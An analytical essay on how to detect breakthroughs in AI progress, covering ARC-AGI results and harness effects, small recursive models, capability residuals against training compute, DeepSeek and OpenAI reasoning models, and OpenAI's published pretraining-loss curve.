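The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, runs the best-known tests of skill-acquisition efficiency. Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1, from 2019, shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a transformation. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has its own rule, which relies only on basic ideas such as objects and simple geometry. ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, uses the same format but needs more steps of reasoning. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people take about 30 seconds on an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and 300 seconds on an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle.

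Brute-force search won the first ARC competition, in 2020, with a score of about 20%. By 2024 the best entry reached 53.5% with test-time training, in which a model adjusts its own parameters on a puzzle's examples before answering. (OpenAI's o1 and o3 made a separate large gain on ARC-AGI-1 at about that time.) Scores fell on the harder ARC-AGI-2. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the team NVARC won with 24.03%, again using test-time training, along with large amounts of synthetic data. ARC Prize put the cost at $0.20 a task.

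A year later the winning score had risen from 24% to 91.25%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen won and that four teams passed 85%. The rise may not reflect a single breakthrough. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22% on the public leaderboard and attributes the result to many design and training choices. The system used a 176-billion-parameter open model, fitted onto four modest graphics chips. Several copies of the model wrote and tested programs for each puzzle, and another reviewed their answers. For that entry at least, much of the gain probably came from the stronger general model, and so from the large amount of data used to train it.

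There is also evidence that developers' training data includes ARC puzzles. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3, the model's reasoning used the correct colour for each number in the grids, even though, according to *ARC-AGI-3*, the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colour code. A developer can also generate millions of similar puzzles, check the solutions automatically and train on them. In Chollet's formula, such training raises priors without raising intelligence.

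In March 2026 the foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, which it designed to be harder to prepare for. The test uses small turn-based games on a 64 × 64 grid with no instructions or stated goal, so the player has to work out what the controls do, what counts as winning and how to win. To score a level, the number of moves a typical successful person took is divided by the number the AI took, and the result is squared. If the person took 10 moves, an AI that takes 20 gets 25%, and one that takes 100 gets 1%. Later levels count for more.

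At launch the best frontier model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. By July Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2%, according to The Decoder. Later scores depend heavily on the harness, the software that passes the game to the model and stores its memory. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The provider adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and summarises long histories.

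| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google DeepMind) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 81.2% | – |

The figures for GPT-6 Astra come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the rest come from Faisal. By early December, GPT-6 Astra had passed 90% on ARC-AGI-3 with the adapter, but no model had done so with the standard harness. A forecaster who had chosen 90% as a milestone would therefore need to know which setup counted. Chollet told The Decoder that general-purpose settings are fair if every customer can use them, which seems reasonable for judging what a model can do. But allowing them also means that a change in the test software can look like a change in the model.

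With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. OpenAI had estimated that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games, so Astra's 99.9% is far above ordinary human performance, even allowing for the different set of games. A model trained on far more text than anyone could read can now learn a new game from less experience than a person needs. The human data gap concerns the data needed to train a model, so it is a poor guide to how fast the finished model learns a small, well-defined task.

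This way of learning is also very expensive. The best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 for each game they tried, plus $5 for each one they completed. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) finds that costs can differ more than a thousandfold between AI systems with similar accuracy. A score reported without its cost is therefore weak evidence of a better method.

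*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that ARC may measure aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle rather than general learning. ARC Prize partly agrees. It calls Astra a "step-function change" but does not claim that it is AGI, and notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most real work. The foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027 to test whether AI can come up with new ideas.

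### Small models with surprising scores

A breakthrough in sample efficiency from outside the large companies might first appear as a tiny model with an implausibly good score. Tiny models have achieved such scores on ARC several times, and researchers have since worked out where most of the scores came from.

In June 2025 Sapient, a Singapore research lab, published the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM). It has 27 million parameters, and Sapient reported that it scored 41% on ARC-AGI-1 after training on only about 1,000 puzzles. Posts about it on X drew more than 4 million views. Sapient attributed the score to a brain-inspired design in which a slow planning module and a fast working module take turns updating the model's internal state.

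ARC Prize then tested HRM on puzzles that Sapient had never seen. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports that HRM scored 32% on ARC-AGI-1, at $1.48 a puzzle, but only 2% on ARC-AGI-2. HRM's result on ARC-AGI-1 was therefore real. The team followed up with ablations, experiments that remove or replace one part of a system to see how much it matters.

The brain-inspired design mattered little. An ordinary transformer (the standard network behind language models) of the same size came within about 5 percentage points of HRM's score. Most of the benefit came from a loop that feeds the model's draft answer back to it for revision. One round of revision added 13 points, and allowing up to eight passes doubled the score. Poggio Lab likewise reports that a flat network matches HRM's two modules on Sudoku.

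HRM also transferred less of what it learned between puzzles than its score suggested. Sapient had trained it on 960 puzzles, including the worked examples, but not the hidden answers, from the 400 test puzzles. When ARC Prize trained it on the examples from those 400 alone, it still scored 31%. When HRM answers a puzzle, it receives only the new grid and an identification code, not the examples, so it must have learned the rule for that code during training. It can't attempt a puzzle whose code is new to it. Sapient also trained it on hundreds of rotated, flipped and recoloured copies of each puzzle, which in effect built in the assumption that a puzzle's rule still holds after those changes.

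The revision loop also works on another type of puzzle. In *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026), an improved HRM raised accuracy on very hard Sudoku from 54.5% to 96.9%. But this required separate training on Sudoku, and neither the trained model nor its skills carried over from one type of puzzle to the other.

Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model, also from 2025, kept the loop but replaced the two modules with a single network of 7 million parameters. It scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, and the paper describing it won ARC Prize's top paper award that year. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) found that almost 11 points of the model's ARC-AGI-1 score came from generating 1,000 answers to altered versions of each puzzle and choosing the most common one. Accuracy fell to zero when the code identifying each puzzle was replaced with a blank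 or random one.

In Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, a small transformer trained from scratch for an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card scored 44% on the 400 public test puzzles. The run cost about a sixth of a cent per puzzle, several hundred times less than HRM's run on the hidden set. It used much the same method as HRM, training on the test puzzles' own examples and learning a code for each puzzle. Its data and score were also similar to HRM's, so the advance is mostly that it needed less compute. The model scored 7% on ARC-AGI-2.

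A program can reach a respectable score on ARC-AGI-2 without a neural network. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes AlexNot, which searches for short rules to explain each puzzle. It scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 set at a cost of $0.000035 a puzzle. A version of it also rediscovered known equations in physics and biology from sparse data, which is better evidence that its abilities carry over to other tasks than there is for the three neural models. However, AlexNot starts with hand-built pattern detectors, so some of its efficiency comes from its designers' knowledge.

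Small models have kept improving. Faisal reports that in 2026 a 76-million-parameter model trained from scratch scored 35.69% on ARC-AGI-2's public leaderboard, compared with HRM's 2% on hidden puzzles a year earlier. How much of this improvement is due to sample efficiency depends on how many synthetic puzzles the model was trained on. The model would also be worth testing on something other than ARC.

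### How useful the signpost is

False alarms are common, which fits the earlier base-rate calculation. HRM, EfficientZero and the BabyLM winners all looked like large gains in learning from little data, but none led to a broadly capable model trained from so little data. Checking such claims is cheap when the code is public. ARC Prize's run of HRM on the hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles took about nine hours and cost $148.50. The ablations took more work, but a small team could do them.

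A stricter trigger would help, such as a language model that does as well on broad tests as one trained on at least 100 times as much text. Its developer would have to rule out distillation. Independent researchers would need to reproduce the result at two or more model sizes, because many techniques that help small models help less as models grow. Nothing described above meets this standard.

The lead time depends on where the discovery happens. If academics or hobbyists published a method that met the standard, outsiders might have months or longer before a developer used it in a frontier model, since someone would first have to make it work at scale. A company that made the same discovery could keep it secret, leaving outsiders with little or no warning. Even a finished model's abilities can be hard to see. GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores puzzled OpenAI until it looked into the test settings.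 ARC-AGI-3 also provides little lead time, because frontier models went from under 1% to nearly 100% within nine months of its launch.

Companies also have the best view of the data gap itself, because they know how many tokens and practice attempts each model needed.

### Whether AI needs to learn as people do

The absence of this signpost is only mildly reassuring, because AI could transform the economy while remaining a very inefficient learner. Patel makes this case himself. A person who had to read all the public code on GitHub to become a competent programmer would not be worth training, but a company may be able to afford the same inefficiency in a model because it trains the model once and spreads the cost over billions of uses. Developers can also collect enough examples of common office tasks because people do them so often.

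Scientific results may point the same way. Faisal says Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, with Claude's help. If so, Claude contributed without anything like a child's ability to learn from little data.

Patel's doubts concern jobs that often involve problems unlike anything in the training data. He includes software engineering among them and would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than it is now. He says AI companies plan to handle such jobs by first automating AI research and then having the automated researchers solve sample efficiency. If that plan works, the data gap will close only after AI has taken over much of the research, which would be too late to serve as a warning for forecasters.

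## Capability out of proportion to training compute

When a model scores much higher than expected for its training compute, the cause may be a better method. The residual is the model's capability score minus the score expected for its compute and release date. A large residual could reveal a gain that measuring sample efficiency would miss, but it doesn't identify the new method.

Suppose a tenfold rise in training compute adds 10 points on some capability scale, and models scatter around the line for their date with a standard deviation of 4 points. A model 12 points above the line is three standard deviations out, and gaining those 12 points from compute alone would take 10^(12/10), or about 16, times as much compute. If the scatter is normally distributed, about one model in 740 lands that far above the line by chance, so an observer who scored 200 models a year would get a false alarm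 roughly every four years.

The factor of 16 is a compute-equivalent gain, the compute the old method would need to match a result divided by the compute the new method used. The release date matters because ordinary efficiency gains raise the line every year. If methods improve sixfold a year, the line rises by 7.8 points, and an ordinary model would score almost two standard deviations above last year's line.

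### Building a capability index

The method needs a scale that lasts for years, and single benchmarks don't. Weak models score close to zero on a hard benchmark and strong ones close to 100% on an easy one, so the scores stop distinguishing between them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, combines 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. It assumes that

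score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, and the slope sets how fast scores rise around that point. The researchers fit all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. Two models that never took the same test can then be compared through other models that took both. On the resulting scale, the original GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65.

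The fit uses no information about dates or compute, so it doesn't assume the relationship that a residual is supposed to test. The researchers add compute in a second step:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is how much capability rises with extra compute, and b is the quality of the training method, so b is effectively a residual. The estimate of k comes from Meta's Llama models, because models of different sizes in one family share the same methods and data. The average was 0.168, so ten times the compute adds about 0.39 units of capability. That is roughly 9 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's published rescaling of these units, and close to the 10 points in the invented example. Among the best models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

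Estimates of compute-equivalent gain are sensitive to k, which ranged from 0.12 to 0.20 across the three Llama families. A model 0.5 units above the line has a compute-equivalent gain of 12 if k is 0.20 and 64 if it is 0.12. The yearly efficiency estimate has the same problem and ranges from 1 to 50. An index is therefore more reliable for identifying unusual models than for measuring how much compute their methods save.

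Better data can also make a model more capable than its training compute would predict. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that data quality explains much of what people call algorithmic progress. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 were released almost six years apart, but their designs don't seem different enough to explain a million-fold gain. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* estimates that efficiency improves only about 1.6-fold a year when data and model size stay fixed.

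### How soon an acceleration would show

A new method might speed up the whole field instead of producing one outlier. To test how quickly the index would reveal this, the Rosetta Stone researchers simulated AI progress with a known change of pace. In a typical simulation, about 600 models appeared over ten years, and each was tested on a random quarter of 30 benchmarks. The researchers then fitted two joined straight lines to the frontier models, with the meeting point estimated as part of the fit. They counted an acceleration as detected if the second line was steeper than the first by more than a set ratio.

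With moderate noise, a doubling of the pace could be detected within two to three months. Larger accelerations were hardly any faster to detect. Noise mattered far more, and an eightfold increase in noise made detection take about four times as long. Detection was also slower if only a quarter of the models followed the faster pace.

In simulations with no acceleration, the method raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the data. If one in ten of the periods examined contained a real doubling and the method caught every one, there would be about 34 false alarms for every 10 true ones, so an alarm would be right 23% of the time. The researchers recommend using the method alongside other evidence to decide what to investigate.

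On real data, the method found a break in April 2024, when the frontier's pace rose from 0.352 to 0.689 units a year. This 1.95-fold increase was just under the researchers' threshold of 2, so their detector would have missed it. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* ran a similar analysis on 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025. It found a break in the same month and a 1.85-fold speed-up (90% interval: 1.3 to 3.1).

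This break comes five months before OpenAI released o1-preview, the first of the reasoning models that probably caused most of the acceleration. The early date may result from the fitting method. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that reasoning models brought both a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as steep. The fit uses two joined lines, which can't represent a jump, so the closest match to the data may put the break too early.

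Both analyses came more than a year after the change. Someone running the detector continuously could have noticed it sooner, but would have had very little data at first. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the median leading model since early 2024 has stayed at the top of the index for about seven weeks. Two or three months therefore bring only one or two new leaders, which is weak evidence for a change of slope.

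### Why a small test can miss a large breakthrough

Researchers can also measure a compute-equivalent gain directly, by training small models with and without a new technique and comparing the compute needed to reach the same loss. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* did this for many of the improvements made to language models since the long short-term memory network (LSTM), the leading design before the transformer. Most of them saved less than half the compute. Together they gave a 7.9-fold gain, less than the 21.7-fold gain predicted by multiplying the separate gains, because the improvements partly overlap. Including published estimates for data, tokenizers and other untested changes, the total was still under 100-fold, compared with the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated between 2012 and 2023.

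Scale seems to account for most of the gap. The researchers trained LSTMs and transformers at several sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and found that the transformer's advantage grew from 7.9-fold at an easily reached loss to 29-fold at a lower one. They extrapolate that it reaches 352-fold at the compute notable models used in 2023. The Chinchilla study's correction to how developers divided compute between model size and data gave a further 3.7-fold gain at that scale, and much less for small models. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes make up 88% of the 3,360-fold gain that the researchers could reconstruct. For someone training a model with only 10^16 FLOP, the decade's algorithmic progress may have been about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold they attribute to Moore's law.

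Epoch AI points out that the conclusions about training at 10^23 FLOP are extrapolated from experiments that used less than 10^18 FLOP. The exact multipliers are therefore uncertain, though a separate set of experiments supports the general pattern.

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, tested techniques on small versions of GPT-2. Three techniques that should help at any size (layer normalization, rotary position embeddings and FlashAttention) gave a combined gain of up to 3.5-fold. FlashAttention speeds up training without reducing the number of operations, so some of that gain may not be a saving in FLOP. Techniques that should help mainly at large scale made the smallest models worse and had roughly no net effect on the larger ones tested. Yet from published results, the team estimated much larger gains for large models, of 20- to 50-fold from the transformer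 and about 7-fold from mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of the model for each token.

A small-scale test can miss a large breakthrough. For example, a method might be 20% less efficient than the standard one at 10^18 FLOP, but gain 1.6-fold in relative efficiency with each tenfold rise in compute. A team that tested it only at 10^18 FLOP would reject it, even though it would break even at about 3 × 10^18 FLOP and be 21 times as efficient at 10^25 FLOP.

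Something similar happened with multi-query attention, a 2019 technique that reduces the memory a model needs. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a guest post for Epoch AI about the same experiments, Josephson (2025) explains that researchers first tried the technique mainly on small models. Memory wasn't a problem for those, so the benefit wasn't obvious until models grew.

The natural remedy is to test at several sizes. The imaginary method's relative efficiency would rise from 0.8 at 10^18 FLOP to 1.3 at 10^19 and 2.0 at 10^20. The largest test would take about three days on a single H100 chip at 40% utilisation, so academics could easily afford it. But they would have to guess whether the trend continues for another five orders of magnitude. Josephson argues that large companies have an advantage here, because their "small" experiments can use hundreds of H100s. Davidson,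 whose view Josephson discusses, thinks that researchers can extrapolate from smaller runs, and that progress hasn't slowed even though few organisations can afford the largest ones. Both could be right, in which case a company would recognise the method months or years before outsiders could be confident about it.

Scale-dependence can also cause false alarms if the baseline is out of date. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives the example of a developer that trains the same mixture-of-experts design with more compute each year. The design's efficiency seems to grow by 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but it stays at twice that of an ordinary transformer. Observers should therefore calculate residuals from a line fitted to recent models.

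### DeepSeek V3 and R1

The best-known alarm of this kind followed the Chinese company DeepSeek's release of V3 on December 26, 2024, and R1, a reasoning model built on V3, on January 20, 2025. On January 27, Nvidia lost about 17% of its market value, nearly $600 billion, as investors worried that advanced AI might need far fewer chips than they had assumed.

DeepSeek reported that V3's final training run took 2.788 million GPU-hours on Nvidia H800 chips. At $2 an hour, that cost about $5.6 million, the figure that drew public attention. V3 has 37 billion active parameters and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. At six operations per active parameter per token, that is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, or 3.4 × 10^24 including later training. Llama 3.1 405B took about 11 times as much compute to train and was probably no better.

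DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for V3 left out the experiments that led up to the final run, so it shouldn't be compared with a competitor's whole budget. Epoch AI estimates that final runs made up about 10% of what OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024. If DeepSeek's proportions were similar, V3 cost closer to $56 million in compute.

V3's weights and training hours had been public for a month by the day of the crash, so an analyst could have calculated its residual at the end of December. DeepSeek had also published its version of mixture of experts in 2024, reporting that a model built with it matched Meta's Llama 2 7B with 40% of the compute. The market's reaction was therefore a slow indicator and added no new information about the method.

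Whether V3 was on trend depends on the assumed rate of progress. A good comparison is Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released about six months earlier. The research group METR measures the length of software task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. Epoch AI lists results of 18.5 minutes for V3 and 18.7 for Claude. Epoch estimates Claude's training compute at 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP, so V3 did about as well with an eighth as much. The table shows how much of that eightfold gain remains after allowing for ordinary progress.

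| Assumed yearly gain in efficiency | Unexplained gain if Claude was six months older | If Claude was a year older |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 4.5× | 2.6× |
| 6× | 3.1× | 1.3× |
| 10× | 2.4× | none |
| 60× | none | none |

Amodei argued at the time that V3 was an expected point on an existing cost curve, partly because Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet well before its release. That timing favours the last column, but the estimate of Claude's compute matters even more. V3's gain over Claude could be anywhere from 3 to 41 across the range of compute estimates that fit Amodei's statement about Claude's cost.

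Llama 3.1 405B is a less useful comparison because, according to a commenter on *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a lot of compute made up for its inefficient methods. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, from September 2024, used only 2.3 times as much compute as V3, but did much worse on METR's tasks. V3 was probably somewhat ahead of the trend, but there's no good evidence that it was far ahead.

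R1 scored 139 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, between o1-preview's 135 and o1's 142. Training R1 from V3 took less than a fifth of the compute used to train V3. R1 mattered for policy because it showed that another company could reproduce OpenAI's original breakthrough in reasoning with relatively little additional compute, about four months after o1-preview came out.

### OpenAI's o1 and o3

OpenAI made o1 by using reinforcement learning to train a model to reason at length before answering. The starting model was probably GPT-4o, and the extra training probably added less than 20% to its training compute. This makes o1 an unusually clean test of the residual method, because an observer can compare it with its predecessor without knowing how much compute either took.

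The table applies the method to index scores from Epoch AI, starting from GPT-4o's score of 128 in May 2024. The expected gain includes 7 points a year for ordinary progress and 0.7 points for the extra compute. The last column uses the standard deviation of 4 from the invented example. Epoch AI refits the index as new results arrive, so these scores differ slightly from those given earlier.

| Model | Release | Gain over GPT-4o | Expected gain | Residual | Standard deviations |
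|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 6.9 | 3.1 | 3.8 | 0.9 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 14.0 | 4.9 | 9.0 | 2.3 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 18.4 | 7.3 | 11.1 | 2.8 |

OpenAI's o1 is the strongest candidate for a breakthrough since 2020. Yet o1-preview would not have looked unusual, and even o3 would not have reached a threshold of three standard deviations. The o3 row is the least certain, because OpenAI may have based the model on GPT-4.1.

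The index missed the jump partly because it averages over many skills. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* looked at individual benchmarks. It fitted a curve relating training compute to scores for OpenAI's GPT models, then used the curve to estimate how much compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much. Across several benchmarks and models, the central estimate was about tenfold, with a range from 1 to 100. Gains were large in mathematics, where software can check answers, and negligible in about 10% of the benchmarks, such as guessing where someone took a photograph.

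About half of the improvement probably came from reasoning training and half from longer answers. This estimate is based on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which users can run with or without extended reasoning. It assumes that Claude 3.7 was essentially Claude 3.5 with reasoning training added, which Anthropic hasn't confirmed. If the total gain was tenfold, the training and the longer answers each multiplied effective compute by about three.

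A more sensitive version of the test would look for a large residual on several related benchmarks, even if the overall index had hardly moved. It would have flagged o1-preview at release, but it would also raise more false alarms because there are many groups of benchmarks to check. The test wasn't needed for o1-preview, since OpenAI announced that it had a new method and journalists had reported on the project beforehand.

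Compute tracking became a more misleading guide to capability after o1. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 that August. GPT-5 scored 13 points higher, although Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that it took less training compute. GPT-4.5 was a much bigger pretrained model, but Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that many people found it disappointing.

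### What can imitate a breakthrough

Distillation can make a model's training method look far more efficient than it is. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the BERT language model's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. That apparent gain of more than thirtyfold leaves out the compute used to train BERT. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek partly distilled V3 from an early version of R1, so V3's apparent efficiency may be overstated in the same way.

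An analyst can account for distillation by asking the developer which teacher model it used and adding that model's compute to the total. If the developer won't say, the model's rank can help. Distilled models seldom do much better than their teachers, so a large residual is stronger evidence of a breakthrough in the world's best model than in one several points behind. But the best model may have been distilled from a stronger one that its developer hasn't released. Distillation matters less for the trend across the whole field, where including distilled models changed the Rosetta Stone estimate only from sixfold to fivefold a year.

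Leaked test questions raise scores without improving ability. The best check is to write new questions after the model has finished training and see whether its score drops. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* uses an easier test for the industry as a whole, comparing 9 benchmarks on which leading developers had published results, and so had a reason to do well, with 10 on which they hadn't. Estimated capability was 0.12 units higher on the first group, equivalent to under three months of progress, and random splits often produced differences of similar size. Cheating therefore probably doesn't explain the overall trend, but an average over many models could easily hide one model that did cheat.

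Narrow tuning is harder to separate from real progress, because the skill is genuine but doesn't carry over to other work. The obvious check is to test models on tasks that developers haven't targeted. WeirdML is a set of unusual machine-learning problems in which a model has five attempts to submit working code, without outside tools. Of the four capability measures Epoch AI tested, WeirdML was the only one on which progress didn't accelerate with reasoning models. That suggests the acceleration was partly specific to mathematics and programming, though WeirdML has only about a year of results from before those models.

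Comparing scores across fields also helps. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 170 on a mathematics version of the index and 164 on a software engineering version. That six-point difference is half the 12-point residual in the invented example. Specialisation can hide a breakthrough, since a model that excels in one field may get a low overall score.

A model can score higher by using heavy computation at answer time, which training compute doesn't include. Extended reasoning made Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answers 10 to 20 times as long. Testers can check for this by giving old and new models the same budget for each question, or by plotting scores against the price of running the test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of achieving a given benchmark score has fallen five- to tenfold a year. If a new model has a high residual but costs more to run than that trend predicts, extra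 spending probably explains much of its score. Some ARC-AGI results would fail this check. But a method that turns extra answering time into better answers can itself be a breakthrough, as o1's was, so a result that fails the check should be examined more closely rather than dismissed.

These checks don't fully distinguish a new method from better data, since both improve results without more compute. If the developer has published enough detail, an independent team can tell the two apart by training models on the same data with the old and new methods.

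### When developers keep their compute secret

Outsiders can run most of the checks, but the residual depends on training compute, which many developers keep secret. If outside estimates of compute are typically wrong by a factor of three, they add 4.8 points of uncertainty to the invented example. Combined with the original scatter of 4 points, this gives a standard deviation of 6.2, so a model 12 points above the line is only 1.9 standard deviations out. Among 200 models, the observer should expect about six to land that far above the line by chance each year, instead of one every four years.

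Estimates of training compute can realistically be off by a factor of several. Epoch AI's interval for GPT-5 runs from 2 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 FLOP, a tenfold range that corresponds to about 9 points on the index. Anthropic's December 2026 disclosure led one experienced forecaster to cut an estimate of the Opus 4 models' compute to a quarter of its previous value.

Some published estimates of training compute can't be used here because researchers inferred them from benchmark scores. Epoch AI's estimate of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4o is one example. Inferring compute this way means assuming that GPT-4o's methods were about as efficient as other developers', so the residual (the capability that compute doesn't explain) would be close to zero however good those methods were.

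Gaps in the data also distort the trend used for comparison. In the discussion of *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, its author notes that o1 may have reached the level of xAI's Grok 3 earlier and with less compute. Without an estimate for o1, Grok 3 becomes the starting point for that level, and later improvement appears too fast.

A developer doesn't have these problems with its own models, because it knows its compute and can train models of several sizes with last year's methods for comparison. Davidson thinks companies probably calculate their efficiency gains this way. In his hypothetical example, a company trains a 2026 model on 3 × 10^25 FLOP, and its 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match it, a gain of about 3.3. The company then uses the 2026 methods to train a smaller model on 10^25 FLOP, its 2025 budget. The old methods would have needed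 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match that model, so the gain at the old scale is 2.5, and the rest appears only with more compute. Davidson wants companies to publish both figures. Outsiders could then see how fast a company's methods were improving and how much of the improvement depended on larger training runs.

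## Pretraining loss as an internal measure of progress

Companies rarely publish their efficiency gains, but in late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each published a history of their models' pretraining loss. Researchers inside a company watch the loss while a model is training. It falls with more compute, better data or a better method. Calculating it doesn't require an estimate of compute, which is the biggest source of error in an outsider's residual.

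### How loss is calculated

A language model gives a probability to every token that could come next in a text. To measure its loss, researchers take a text the model has never seen and look up the probability it gave to each token that actually came next. The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains this with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose that a model gives "really" a probability of 0.1 after reading "I", then gives "like" 0.5 and "chocolate" 0.02. Its loss on those three words is

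−(ln 0.1 + ln 0.5 + ln 0.02) / 3 = (2.30 + 0.69 + 3.91) / 3 = 2.30

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, which is 10 here. The model's average uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among ten equally likely tokens. A better model that gave the words probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.08 would have a loss of 1.61 and a perplexity of 5.

A model that predicts text well can also compress it. With an ideal code, the number of bits per token needed to store a text equals the model's loss on it, so a model with a loss of 2.3 bits per token saves one bit per token over a model with a loss of 3.3. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that most AI methods only harness the intelligence that comes from training a good compressor. On that view, loss tracks the main source of new capabilities.

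Developers can measure loss throughout pretraining, which comes before reinforcement learning, safety testing and release. Researchers also use the losses of small models to forecast those of larger ones. If the loss of a large run ends well below the forecast, its developer knows months before any customer that something has changed. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an "excellent research tool" partly because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Lorica points out that loss has remained a useful measure while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

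Lower loss doesn't guarantee better answers. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that choosing the model with lower perplexity can mean choosing the less accurate one. For example, two models might answer 100 questions with two options each. The first gives the right option a probability of 0.55 every time, so it gets every question right, with an average loss of 0.60. The second gives the right option 0.95 on 90 questions and 0.2 on the other 10. It gets those 10 wrong, but its average loss is only 0.21 because it gives the right option such a high probability on the other 90. This mismatch between loss and accuracy is mostly a problem when comparing similar models on a narrow task. It is a poor explanation for a large, sustained fall in loss on varied text.

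### OpenAI's curve

On November 22, 2026, Pachocki published OpenAI's figures for how well 13 models, starting with GPT-3.5, predict a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code that they didn't train on. Code is fairly predictable, so the losses are low. GPT-4o's is about 0.904 and GPT-4.5's about 0.876, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), an article on a Japanese site. Those are perplexities of 2.47 and 2.40.

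The loss curve is nearly flat for most of its length. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz on Don't Worry About the Vase, notes that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. The exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model. Loss began to fall with GPT-5.3 and had fallen a long way by GPT-6.2. It was lower still for an unreleased internal model.

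Pachocki extrapolates from this that "further transformative capabilities" should appear at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 (a perplexity of about 2). He says he doesn't know what they will be and that developers may not be testing for them. He proposes that developers agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross a limit until they reach a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. His example is a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning.

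Someone watching the loss curve would know that models were improving but not which capabilities they were about to gain. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, responded that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki also lists loss's distance from practical tests among the difficulties with his proposal.

### The break in February 2026

Two days later, METR published an analysis of the same data. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two joined straight lines to the released models' losses, leaving out the internal model. The lines meet in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before then and about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. OpenAI would have needed about 15 months at the earlier rate to improve by as much as GPT-4.5 improved on GPT-4o, compared with about two months at the later rate. Loss would cross Pachocki's 0.68 to 0.70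 window in about seven weeks at the later rate.

The steep line covers only about nine months, and the flat line includes fewer separate pretraining runs than models. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have losses within 0.002 of each other, probably because they share most of their pretraining. The slopes are therefore less certain than a fit to 13 independent points would suggest.

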